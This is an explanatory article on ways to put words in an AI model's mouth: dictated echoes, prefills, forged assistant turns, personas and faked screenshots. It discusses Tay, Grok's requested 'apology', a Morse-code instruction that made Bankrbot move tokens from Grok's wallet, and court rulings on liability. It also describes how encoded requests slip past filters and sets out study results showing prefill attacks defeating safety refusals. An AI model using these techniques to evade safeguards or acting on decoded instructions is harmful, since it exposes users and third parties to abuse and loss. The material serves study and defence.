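# Features that let users put words in an AI model's mouth

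## How a chat transcript is built and who can write in it

AI chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude display a conversation as an exchange between a user and a language model. Readers generally assume that everything on the model's side came from the model, but several ordinary product features make that assumption unsafe. A user can ask the model to repeat a dictated sentence (an echo request). A developer can write the first words of a reply and have the model continue (a prefill), or can insert or rewrite an earlier reply (a forged turn). Users and developers can both give the model a persona, meaning a name, character or manner to adopt. Many products let a user publish a copy of a conversation on the company's own site, at a web address called a shared link. Someone without access to the product can still fake a screenshot of a conversation.

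Most ways of putting words in a model's mouth don't require breaking into a system. They work because of how chat software stores a conversation and passes it to the model, which is simpler than it looks on screen.

### One long text

A large language model is a program that continues text. It works on tokens, which are often words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, the model computes *P*(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), the probability of each token that could come next. The software then draws one at random according to those probabilities, a step that *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) describes as sampling from the distribution. It adds the chosen token to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text. The formula has no term for whether the user or the model wrote a token, so authorship can only make a difference if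 something in the text marks it.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a chatbot produces replies from a transcript. Developers first train a model to predict how documents continue. They can then give it a dialogue that ends just after the label "Assistant", and the model fills in what such an assistant would plausibly reply. One early version of the technique placed fourteen sample conversations, all with a helpful Assistant, before the real one. Developers now add further training that rewards good answers, but the model still replies by continuing the text after the assistant's label.

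Engineers call these labels role tags. Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is your favorite color?", gets the answer "My favorite color is green," and then asks "Why green?" The screen shows three separate messages, but the model receives a single string. In that string, each message sits between a marker that opens a user's or assistant's turn and a marker that closes it. After the last user turn, the string ends with a marker that opens a new assistant's turn. In many products, a system message with the developer's instructions, which the user never sees, comes before the conversation. The whole string is the model's context.

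If the transcript lacks the empty marker at the end, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying, according to *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The formats also differ from model to model. The guide compares two chat models built from the same base model. One puts a marker naming the speaker before each message, while the other marks only where the user's messages start and end and leaves the assistant's words between them unmarked.

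*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes what each tag is supposed to tell the model about the text under it. Text under the user's tag comes from outside, may be hostile and needs a response. Text under the tool tag, such as a web page the model has fetched, is information the model can use, but it should never follow instructions found there. Text under the assistant's tag is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue.

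How far models keep to this is less clear. The tags have some effect: *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that changing only a passage's role label, while keeping its text identical, changed how readily models flagged an error in it. But Ye and colleagues found that models identify a speaker more by how the text sounds than by its tag. When they removed every tag from a short conversation about gardening, a classifier that read one model's internal state still assigned the passages of model reasoning an average 83% probability of being reasoning, compared with 85% when the tags were in place.

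### The caller supplies the history

Developers reach a model through an API, an interface that takes a request from their program and returns the model's reply. Many of these APIs are stateless, meaning they keep no memory of earlier requests. This is the default for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, and OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each text request as "independent and stateless."

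To get an answer to "Why green?", the developer's program has to send all three messages. The program sends the sentence about green back to the company whose model produced it, and attaches the label "assistant" itself. It doesn't have to send back the same words. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude," and in the guide's three-message example, the developer typed the model's greeting into the code. The model then answers the last question with that greeting in its context, exactly as if it had written the greeting itself.

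So the label "assistant" records a claim about authorship. It is closer to the name printed before a line in a play than to a signature. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, contains both the claim and the exception to it. Its list of roles defines an assistant message as one "sampled from the language model," and a few paragraphs later it allows developers to send "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated. The application sets the role of every message. (This is the wording of October 2025. The main changes that OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list for the revision of August 2026 concern other subjects.)

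Under the same rules, an assistant message has no authority, so instructions inside it do not bind the model as instructions from the developer or the user would. An inserted message therefore should not work as a way to instruct the model, but this is only the intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully match the document. The message also remains a record of what the model has said, which causes most of the problems.

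Developers can now have the AI company store the conversation instead. OpenAI lets a program retrieve a stored conversation by its identifier, and recommends its newer interface partly because it can keep track of earlier turns. Anthropic has a similar feature in beta, in which a conversation expires five minutes after the last request. Both companies still accept a history supplied by the caller. Some parts of a reply get more protection than others. In Anthropic's sample response, the block containing the model's reasoning has a signature, a string of characters attached to it, but the block containing the visible answer has none.

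The caller doesn't have to be a developer, either. Many businesses add a chatbot to their website by installing a ready-made plugin, which may store the conversation on a server run by the website or the plugin company, in storage provided by the AI company, or in the visitor's own browser. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 of these plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* and found that eight send the history from the browser without checking whether someone has altered it. A visitor to a site with one of these eight plugins can write in the assistant's turns as freely as the developer can.

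In a company's own chat app, the user normally types only into the user's turns, and the company manages the rest. The transcript on the screen can still differ from the context the model receives. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software shortens it, prioritizing the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts are left.

### Four parties to one sentence

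Ordinary speech has a similar complication. In *Footing*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1979) argued that the everyday notion of a "speaker" is too coarse. According to EMCAwiki, an online reference work on conversation analysis, he distinguished between the animator, who utters the words; the author, who selected them; and the principal, whose ideas or sentiments they express. Goodwin's *Interactive Footing* (2007) applies the scheme to a story in which a woman named Ann quotes her husband, Don. Ann is the animator of the quoted line and Don is its author. Larsen's *ChatGPT og afsenderroller* (2024) applies Goffman's roles to ChatGPT.

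Text from an AI product involves four distinct parties: whoever chose the words, the system that produced them, the site or account that displays them, and the reader who attributes them to a particular speaker. The first two correspond roughly to Goffman's author and animator. The reader supplies his principal, usually taking it to be "the model" or the company behind it. The site or account is listed separately because a logo or web address can persuade a reader even when the words do not.

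When a user asks an open question and the model answers "My favorite color is green," the model both chose and produced the words. The app shows them under the model's name, and readers are right to attribute them to the model. The same words can also appear under the model's name in other ways.

With an echo request, the user asks the model to repeat the sentence. The model produces it token by token, and the app displays it on the model's side, but the user chose every word. Ann's listeners could tell from her story that she was quoting, but someone who sees the chat reply without the request has no such context.

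A prefill splits the sentence itself. The older Anthropic guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* happens to use almost this case: the developer asks for Claude's favorite color and then writes the start of the answer, up to the words "it would be green because". The developer has picked the color, and the model supplies only a reason for it. Anthropic's interface returned just the continuation, so anyone who saw the full sentence saw it after the developer's program had joined the two pieces. (Anthropic now accepts prefills only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models.)

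A forged turn is an assistant message that no model produced as written. The developer writes "My favorite color is green" into an earlier assistant message, or changes "orange" to "green" in a real answer, and then asks "Why green?" The model then generates a real reply about a preference it never stated.

Personas are a less clear case. If a developer instructs the model to play Ivy, a gardener who loves green, a customer who asks about colors will be told that Ivy's favorite is green. The model both chose and produced the words of that answer, but the preference came from the developer. Because the customer cannot see the instruction, they cannot tell Ivy's tastes from the model's default behavior.

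A shared link displays a chat on the AI company's own site without adding any words to it. The page includes the sentence the user chose, however the user obtained it. A fabricated screenshot doesn't involve the company at all. Someone types the sentence into a picture of a chat window and posts it from a social media account. Readers may believe the model wrote the sentence, although no model was run.

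### Two kinds of victim

Some of these routes give the model a false record of what it has said, while others mislead people or other software about what it has said.

A model is misled only in the sense that its next words follow from a history that did not happen, whether or not it has beliefs. It has little to check that history against. In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) observe that a deployed model's context is its record of what it wrote. They placed identical texts under the assistant's, the user's and the system's tag in 25 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In 13 of them, the internal representation distinguished the assistant-labeled version from the other two. When asked, seven models also identified the assistant-labeled text as theirs. One of these, Qwen3.8-27B, answered "you" with probability 0.77 for text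 under the assistant's tag and at most 0.07 for the same text under another tag.

The successful models were reading the label correctly. The texts in the test did not have to come from the model being tested, so this success doesn't show that models can recognize their own writing. Reading the label correctly doesn't protect a model against a forged turn, because the forger controls the label.

People, by contrast, are misled because they see the output without the context. OpenAI notes that users typically see only the messages meant for them and may not know that developer or system messages exist. The assistant, in turn, cannot know whether there is a separate person at the other end, or how its output relates to what that person sees. The output may also go to a program that acts on it and is even less likely than a person to detect odd wording.

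| Route | Can it mislead the model about its own words? | Can it mislead people or software about the model's words? |
|---|---|---|
| Echo request | Rarely, since the request stays in the context beside the reply | Yes, once the reply travels without the request |
| Prefill | Yes, the model continues an opening it did not write | Yes, if a program joins the opening to the continuation |
| Forged turn | Yes, this is its main effect | Yes, if someone shows the altered transcript to others |
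| Persona | Rarely, since the instruction is in the context | Yes, if readers cannot see the instruction |
| Shared link | Not by itself | Yes, and the company's web address adds credibility |
| Screenshot | No, the model takes no part | Yes |

The two kinds of harm can also follow one another. A model that continues from a forged turn may write something it would otherwise have refused to write, and that new text is authentic. A company could confirm from its logs that its model generated the reply and still give a misleading account if it left out the earlier turns.

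## Asking the model to repeat, translate or sign dictated text

The simplest way to put words in a model's mouth is to dictate text and ask the model to repeat, translate or sign it. Chatbots usually comply because people often have good reasons to ask. For example, a tourist may want a phrase translated into Portuguese, or an office worker may want a letter with a name at the bottom.

### How a user's sentence becomes the model's

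When a user asks a model to repeat a dictated sentence, the model generates it word by word rather than copying it. The instruction makes each word of the sentence by far the most likely next word. The company's logs will therefore accurately record that its model generated the text. An account or a website then publishes the reply under the chatbot's name. That attribution hardly matters in a private chat, where the only reader is the person who wrote the sentence, but it matters a great deal on a public account or once the user shares the reply.

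Users control more of the text in some echo requests than in others. A request to repeat fixes every word. A request to translate fixes the meaning but lets the model choose the words. When the user asks the model to decode a message, the words are fixed again, but nobody can read them in the request. A user can also dictate only a position and a signature, by asking for an apology signed with the chatbot's name, and leave the wording to the model. That last kind is probably the most convincing to outsiders, because the reply has the chatbot's usual style. (A name at the bottom of a reply is just more text. A cryptographic signature, which software can check, is something else.)

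Requests to decode or translate text can also get past safety filters. Many companies check incoming text before the model answers it, either against a list of forbidden words or with a second model that estimates whether the request is harmful. These filters check the text as the user typed it, so they can miss an insult written in Morse code, which first becomes readable in the model's reply. They can also miss text in a language they handle badly, or a sentence that the user has split into pieces for the model to join.

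A filter could decode the incoming message, but it would have to decode everything the model can, and it is usually a smaller program that costs less to run. Checking the outgoing text is more reliable because the model has already done the decoding by then. A user can try to evade that check by asking for a coded reply, but then the account publishes only coded text, which is of little use to someone who wants the public to read it.

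### Tay and "repeat after me"

Microsoft launched a chatbot called Tay on Wednesday, March 23, 2016. Anyone could talk to it on Twitter, Kik or GroupMe, and it replied in the style of a teenager. CNN reported that in less than a day it was praising Hitler and wishing death on feminists. Microsoft took it offline on Thursday and apologized on Friday.

Users discovered that if they told Microsoft's bot Tay to "repeat after me," it would post whatever they wrote next. The Verge searched through more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had dictated, according to a report archived in the AI Incident Database. Tay posted the copies from its own account, so they appeared publicly as its own statements.

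Dictation doesn't explain everything Tay posted. The Verge also found that some of the stranger posts came unprompted, and cited one that The Guardian had picked out of an otherwise unremarkable conversation. CNN described other users who tricked the bot into agreeing with hateful statements, which falls between repetition and free composition. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account began by parroting users and ended by generating offensive conversations of its own. Someone who saw a single post in a screenshot couldn't tell how it came about, and CNN's article quotes two of the worst posts without explaining this.

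In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets from Tay." The company blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack," and took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. It did not say what the vulnerability was, as The Next Web's *Microsoft apologizes for its AI chatbot turned racist tweet machine* (2016) pointed out. A spokesperson had told eWeek that users abused Tay's "commenting skills," which is consistent with the repeat function but doesn't name it.

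Journalists and other observers identified Tay's "repeat after me" function as the weakness. They had good evidence that users exploited it, since both the requests and Tay's copies were on Twitter. The public doesn't know whether Microsoft built the function on purpose, according to Wikipedia's article on Tay, which is also in the AI Incident Database.

Filtering was also part of the failure. Microsoft had said that it cleaned and filtered the public data behind Tay, but CNN observed that the same process did not seem to cover what the bot picked up from users. In its apology, Microsoft took responsibility for all of Tay's posts, including those that users had dictated.

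### The apology and the non-apology

Nearly ten years later, a user got a much more believable statement from a chatbot without dictating any of its sentences. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly from its own account on X, formerly Twitter. Around the end of 2025, users were getting it to produce sexualized images of real women and children. One user asked Grok to write a "heartfelt apology note" explaining what had happened. The reply began "Dear Community," expressed deep regret over an image of two young girls that Grok had generated on December 28, said that xAI was reviewing the matter, and ended "Sincerely, Grok."

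Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* reproduces this reply and another that Grok wrote when asked for "a defiant non-apology." The second reply dismissed the image as "just pixels," suggested that people who couldn't handle innovation should log off, and ended with "Unapologetically, Grok." Other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

The two notes work as a small experiment. The account and the incident stayed the same, but the requested attitude changed, and the attitude of the reply changed with it. The regret in the first note is therefore evidence of what the user asked for, not of any regret at xAI. In Goffman's terms, Grok was both the animator and the author of the phrasing, but the position came from the user, and readers took xAI to be the principal.

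Many newsrooms reported only the first note. In early January, *Is anyone going to take accountability for this?* (Lorenz, 2026) listed The Hill, Newsweek, The Guardian, Ars Technica and Yahoo News among the outlets that had quoted Grok as apologizing. Local affiliates of NBC and CBS put the apology in their headlines. Reuters ran a headline that presented Grok as blaming the images on lapses in safeguards. Techdirt notes that Reuters later changed the headline and added its own reporting.

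Even careful coverage struggled to find accurate verbs for Grok's output. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) put "apology" in quotation marks and explained that a user had requested it and xAI had not posted it, but the article opened by saying that Grok had "admitted" to generating the images. Ars Technica could not reach xAI and found no official acknowledgement on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk.

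The company's silence helps explain the mistake. According to Lorenz, xAI's only official response was an automatic reply to press emails that read "Legacy media lies." The technology journalist Casey Newton told Lorenz he had some sympathy for reporters who asked for comment, got nothing usable and relied on the one text that resembled a response.

That text misled readers about what the company was doing. Grok's sentence about a review by xAI looked like news of a correction, and several outlets reported that Grok was fixing its safeguards. Techdirt cites a Wired count from the following days, when Grok published at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various stages of undress in under five minutes.

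### A decoded message that moved money

The people who misread Grok's apology could have looked up the request that prompted it, but in May 2026 another program read what Grok wrote and acted on it immediately.

Bankrbot is a bot on X that carries out cryptocurrency transactions when users ask for them in ordinary language. The company behind it, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with the service, and Grok's account had one. On May 4, Bankrbot reported that it had sent 3 billion DRB tokens from Grok's wallet to an outside address. The transfer took place on Base, a public blockchain, and did not involve stolen private keys.

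CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the attack from posts on X and the record of the transaction:

1. Grok's wallet held a Bankr membership token, which widened the transfers that Bankr would allow from it.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code, with further formatting that made it harder to read.
3. Grok turned the message into plain English in a public reply. The reply contained a payment instruction and tagged Bankrbot.
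4. Bankrbot read the reply as a command from Grok's account and sent the tokens.

The attacker had since deleted the original post, so CryptoSlate could not examine it and describes the exact wording only from other people's accounts.

The trick depended on which account posted the instruction. Bankr's developer, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls its wallet, and that neither Bankr nor xAI staff do. But Grok's software writes the account's replies to strangers, so a stranger who could dictate a reply could also spend from the wallet. If the attacker had posted the same instruction from a personal account, Bankrbot would presumably have tried to take the money from the attacker's own wallet. Grok solved a puzzle for someone, which is normal for a chatbot. Bankr made the mistake of treating the answer as a decision by the wallet's owner.

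An earlier version of Bankr's software ignored all replies from Grok, so that one language model couldn't feed instructions to another. According to the developer, the latest rewrite lacked this block. Bankr has since added a stronger one.

Accounts of the incident differ in several details, including whether the attacker put the membership token in Grok's wallet, which bears on who was at fault. According to CryptoSlate, the attacker noticed the token there before the attack. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*, the user reportedly sent it there first. If that is right, an outsider could expand the powers of someone else's wallet by sending it a token, and the account's owner never granted those powers.

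Reports also differ on the tokens' value. CryptoSlate puts it at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and the incident database at about $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an AI-generated summary, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and a narrower one in the next. The developer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with holders of the token. Other reports described what the attacker kept as an informal reward for finding the flaw. According to the incident database, the recipient sold the tokens soon after the transfer, and the linked funds were later "returned or converted."

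### Whose statement it is in law

A widely shared prank raised the legal question in December 2023. A visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, told its chatbot to agree with everything the customer said and to call each reply a legally binding offer. He then proposed to buy a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The chatbot accepted and added the dictated phrase, but the dealer did not sell him the car. The visitor had written the price, the acceptance and the claim that the acceptance was binding.

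No court ruled on that offer. China's Hangzhou Internet Court has since ruled on a promise that a chatbot made without a user dictating it, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports. A user asked an AI app about a university, and the app described a campus that did not exist. When he produced proof of the error, the app promised him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) in compensation if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou court. He sued for almost 10,000 yuan and lost in January 2026. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and so cannot make a binding declaration of intent, and that the developer had not authorized the system to make one for the company. It also found that the user had suffered no actual harm.

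A car dealer is in a weaker position than the developer in Hangzhou in one respect, because it installs a chatbot specifically to talk to its customers. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar German case, in which a chatbot on the website of two doctors who perform beauty treatments told visitors that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic surgery. A consumer organization sued over misleading advertising. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the doctors responsible, regardless of the data behind its answers. It allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar argument from Air Canada in 2024.

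Even so, the man who asked for the one-dollar Tahoe would have had a poor case. He had dictated the chatbot's acceptance himself, so he could hardly claim he believed the dealer had agreed. The customers in those disputes, by contrast, had read something the business's chatbot told them and had no obvious reason to doubt it.

The outcome is harder to predict when the dictated text harms someone outside the conversation. The nearest rulings are again German and concern false statements that AI systems made about organizations. In LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court issued an interim order against xAI over a reply that Grok had posted to a user on X. The reply stated that Campact, a campaign group, received a large share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and xAI submitted no response. The court held xAI responsible as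 the operator of the account because it had adopted the statements as its own by presenting them there, even though an AI had written them. If anything, the court thought users would give Grok's claims special weight because Grok describes its statements as based on facts.

The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results, gives fuller reasons. In LG München I (2026), decided on May 28, two publishing companies complained about searches that combined a company name with the German word for a scam. Google's own autocomplete function suggested that word. The overview answered that yes, the business was known for dubious practices, and linked it to companies with which it had no connection. The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims. It found that the overview was Google's own statement, for several reasons:

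- It presented the results in its own words and in a structure of its own.
- It contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.
- Only Google had influence over the AI it offered and the algorithms behind it.

Google argued that users could follow the links and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The court answered that the chance to disprove a statement does not normally release anyone from liability for it, and compared the overview to a newspaper headline that people read without turning to the article. (People have also circulated faked overviews, which are nobody's statement but the forger's.)

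This is not settled law even in Germany. The Munich decision is interim, and Google was set to appeal it, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). A few days later, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view, holding that the overviews were a new format for search results and that Google had no decisive influence over their content, according to The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format*. But the cases differ. The Berlin claimant was a perfume company objecting, under trademark and competition law, to its brand names appearing beside cheaper imitations, and the overview had apparently summarized other websites fairly accurately, whereas in Munich the system had invented the connections.

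None of these decisions concerned text that a user had dictated, and their reasoning would lead to different results in such a case. The Munich court held Google liable because its system had formulated a new answer and added its own claims, and it stressed that the user's search terms were not the issue. Most of this reasoning would not apply to a chatbot that repeats a user's sentence word for word. The Hamburg court relied on the presentation of the text on the company's account, where a dictated post appears just as prominently as any other. On that view, xAI could be liable for an insult written entirely by a user.

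Two further principles in the Munich judgment would matter in such a case. German courts are cautious about treating a company as having adopted someone else's content, and they ask how a reasonable average user would understand the whole situation. They also interpret a statement in context, but consider only the context that its readers could recognize. A request to repeat a sentence would therefore help the company if readers could see it, but probably not if only the company and the user ever saw it.

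The closest court ruling on this point is in a copyright case. Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright* reports that a Munich court held OpenAI liable for lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, and that simple prompts did not shift the liability to the user. The prompts asked for a song's lyrics without supplying any of its content. The court noted that the outcome could be different if a user provoked the output. A user who pastes in a text and asks the model to repeat it does considerably more to produce the output than one who only asks for a song's lyrics.

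A 2025 California law, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. According to DLA Piper, they can still present evidence on foreseeability and on the comparative fault of others. A company could therefore blame the person who dictated the words, but after Tay it would struggle to argue that the request was unforeseeable.

### Limits and what they cost

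Showing the request next to the reply would clear up most misunderstandings for readers who see both, and the Munich court's approach suggests that it could also help a company in court. But people can still quote the reply alone. Grok's apology was a public reply to a public request, and the headlines still left the request out. Requests can also contain private material. Someone who has a medical letter translated may want to share the translation without the accompanying instructions and notes. Showing the request also wouldn't help with a program such as Bankrbot, which looks only for commands.

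A product could instead mark dictated passages as quotations, with a label that stays with the text, but this would inconvenience honest users. A translator wants a clean translation to paste into a document, and a developer's program may fail if an unexpected line precedes the requested text. If the model writes the label, users can ask it to leave the label out. If the app draws the label on the screen, it disappears when someone copies the text. A rule about quotation also wouldn't have covered Grok's apology, because Grok wasn't quoting anyone. The apology needed a note saying that a user had requested a statement of regret. The most sensible compromise is to add such notes only where a chatbot posts publicly under a company's name, not in private chats.

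Companies can also check replies before publishing them. This would have caught much of what users dictated to Tay, and CryptoSlate recommends it as a defense against decoded commands. People could not have checked all of Tay's tweets, because it posted more than 96,000 in about a day, or over one a second. Automatic checks use computing time, delay every reply, and sometimes block harmless replies or let harmful ones through. For example, a museum that translates wartime propaganda, or a lawyer who needs a threatening letter translated into English, asks for the kind of text that a filter will stop.

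The checker also has to account for who will read a reply, because that affects whether the reply is dangerous. Grok's two notes could have been written without any forbidden words. To catch them, xAI would have needed a rule against statements that appear to speak for the company, which would also block a good deal of satire. The instruction to Bankrbot was harmless to human readers and dangerous only because a particular bot obeyed posts of that form. A chatbot's operator cannot keep track of every outside program that might do the same.

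That problem is better solved in the program that receives the model's public text, which should never accept that text as authorization to move money. CryptoSlate suggests a limit on each payment, a list of approved recipients and fresh confirmation from a person, all enforced by ordinary code outside the model. Any one of these could have stopped or reduced the May transfer, however the attacker had disguised the message. Bankr's old rule of ignoring Grok was simpler, but it covered only one account and was lost in a rewrite. Bankr also lets account owners switch off transactions from X replies, but this is of limited use when the service created the wallet automatically and perhaps nobody is watching it.

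Bankr's appeal is that people can send tokens by writing a post. A confirmation screen makes that less convenient, and a list of approved recipients makes it harder to pay someone new. These drawbacks affect only people who move money through a bot, and everyone else can still ask chatbots to repeat, translate and decode whatever they like.

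## Writing the opening of the model's reply

A developer who prefills a reply writes its first words and leaves the model to finish it. AI companies offered the feature for ordinary programming work, and Anthropic recommended it for years. Prefilling is also one of the easiest ways to get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, because models tend to continue an answer that has already begun. Anthropic's newer models no longer accept prefills, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still prefill its replies.

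### What developers used it for

Programs that read a model's answers often need them in a fixed format such as JSON, a common notation for structured data. A JSON object starts with an opening brace, but chatbots tend to start with a friendly sentence, which can make the program fail. Anthropic's older guide therefore advised developers to begin the reply with the brace themselves, so that the model would continue directly with the data. The guide also suggested starting a reply with a character's name in brackets to keep Claude in character during long conversations.

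*Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's current guide, mentions that developers have also used this feature to resume interrupted replies, add reminders to long conversations, and avoid unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Attackers use the same technique to get around refusals of harmful requests.

### Why the first words matter

Call the user's request *x* and the tokens of the reply *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Normally the software samples the first token from *P*(*y*₁ | *x*), the second from *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁), and continues like this to the end. With a prefill, the caller fixes the first *k* tokens, written *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ, and sampling starts at the next one:

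*y*ₖ₊₁ ~ *P*(*y*ₖ₊₁ | *x*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ₖ)

The formula comes from *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), the largest study of the subject so far. Prefilling leaves the request and the model unchanged. But safety training often works by making the model very likely to begin its reply to a harmful request with a refusal, and the prefill replaces that beginning.

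Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that a model asked for help with a weapon begins to cooperate only 1% of the time, but gives the full answer 90% of the time once a cooperative opening is in place. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.9%. If the developer trains the model to refuse at the first word more reliably, so that it begins to cooperate only 0.1% of the time, and the 90% rate stays the same, the chance falls to 0.09%.

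| Invented example | Chance of a cooperative opening | Chance of completing the answer after it | Chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal reply | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Prefilled reply | 100% (the caller typed it) | 90% | 90% |
| Normal reply, after more training | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% |
| Prefilled reply, after more training | 100% (the caller typed it) | 90% | 90% |

The extra training makes the model look ten times safer in an ordinary test but doesn't protect it against a prefill. To protect against prefills, training would have to lower the 90%. If the model had a 5% chance of breaking off at each word, fewer than one answer in twenty would reach 60 words.

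The position of the inserted words matters as well as their content. *What Matters For Safety Alignment? (2026)* compares two prompts that contain the same attack text. In one, the text comes at the end of the user's message, just before the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model treats it as part of a request that it may refuse. In the other, the text comes just after the marker, and the model treats it as the correct start of its own reply. Safety training protected models much better when the text came before the marker.

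### How deep safety training goes

Jason Vega and colleagues had shown by 2023 that simple prefills worked on early open-weight models. The standard explanation came in 2024 from Xiangyu Qi and colleagues. They argued that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, which determine whether the model refuses, so an attack that gets past them succeeds. In the invented example, training has changed the first column but barely changed the second.

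Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested this account by looking inside small open-weight models. The attack was a short, generic phrase of agreement at the start of the reply. It removed nearly all refusals in the four smallest models and most of them in two larger ones:

| Model | Refused harmful requests normally | Refused after the prefill |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
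| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium (14B) | 100% | 15% |

Prefilling seems to work without hiding the harmfulness of the request from the model. Kwon trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, whether a request was harmful. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the classifier gave an average score of 0.975 to the requests that the model went on to answer, 0.966 to those it refused without a prefill, and 0.055 to harmless ones. The prefill could not have changed these scores, because the model processes the prompt before it reaches the prefill. But they do show that the model answered requests that its internal state marked as harmful just as strongly as the ones it refused.

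Recognizing harm still has some influence on refusals when the prefill is less forceful. In that case, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered 29, and it was somewhat more likely to refuse those it had registered as more harmful. Seventy requests are too few to say much about how strong that influence is.

Kwon then looked for the part of the reply where refusal fails. Kwon took the internal pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, added it back at chosen positions in the reply, and counted how many of 100 harmful requests the model refused again. Adding it throughout the reply restored 41% of refusals, and adding it only in the first half restored 42%. Adding it only in the second half restored 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the very start restored 9%. Some of this effect comes from disruption alone, because a random pattern of the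 same strength restored about 14% of refusals on average. Copying in the model's own internal state from a refusal restored 74%, compared with 0% for a random control.

These results support Qi and colleagues on where refusal fails, except that the decision is spread over a stretch of early tokens instead of depending on the first one alone. The stretch is still short, since Kwon's whole window was the prefill and the next 18 tokens, and its first half was only about ten tokens long.

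Kwon's experiment suggests that a prefill works mainly because language models continue whatever text they are given, and that safety training is a fairly weak force in the other direction. Kwon used a base model, which has had no safety training, and blocked the early part of its reply from attending to the prefill. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left it at 64%. If a prefill worked by switching off a safety mechanism, it should not have a comparable effect on a model without one.

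In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) followed the process token by token in newer models, using a method that translates internal states into words from the model's vocabulary. They tracked a refusal signal, based on words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal, based on words such as "dangerous" and "illegal". Both weakened as the model read further into the prefill, but only the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless request by the end of it. Attacks that eventually failed showed stronger refusal signals while the model was writing.

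### How often the attack works

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 23 kinds of prefill. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 plainly harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. They wrote five versions of each kind of prefill for each request, making 115 attempts per request. They counted an answer as harmful only if two judge models both rated it as substantial help. For a fair comparison, they also submitted each request 115 times without a prefill.

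On most of the recent large models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on at least 74% of requests (the rate for GLM-4.7), and on more than 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. When an attacker could try all 23 kinds, the success rate was close to 100% on nearly every model and 75% on the most resistant large model, the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

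Prefills account for only part of these figures. Without a prefill, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 still gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so its safety training was already weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more reliably without a prefill, so the prefill accounted for most of their harmful answers.

Success depended heavily on what the prefill said. Generic agreement, which almost always worked on Kwon's small models, succeeded only 19.6% of the time on average across six large ones. Agreement that mentioned the subject of the request reached 47.1%, and the most effective kind, which imitated an authoritative source, averaged 73.7%. The two studies used different models and defined success differently. Kwon mainly checked whether a refusal was missing, while Struppek and colleagues required detailed, usable help. Whether a three-word opening defeats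 safety training therefore depends on the model and on what counts as defeat.

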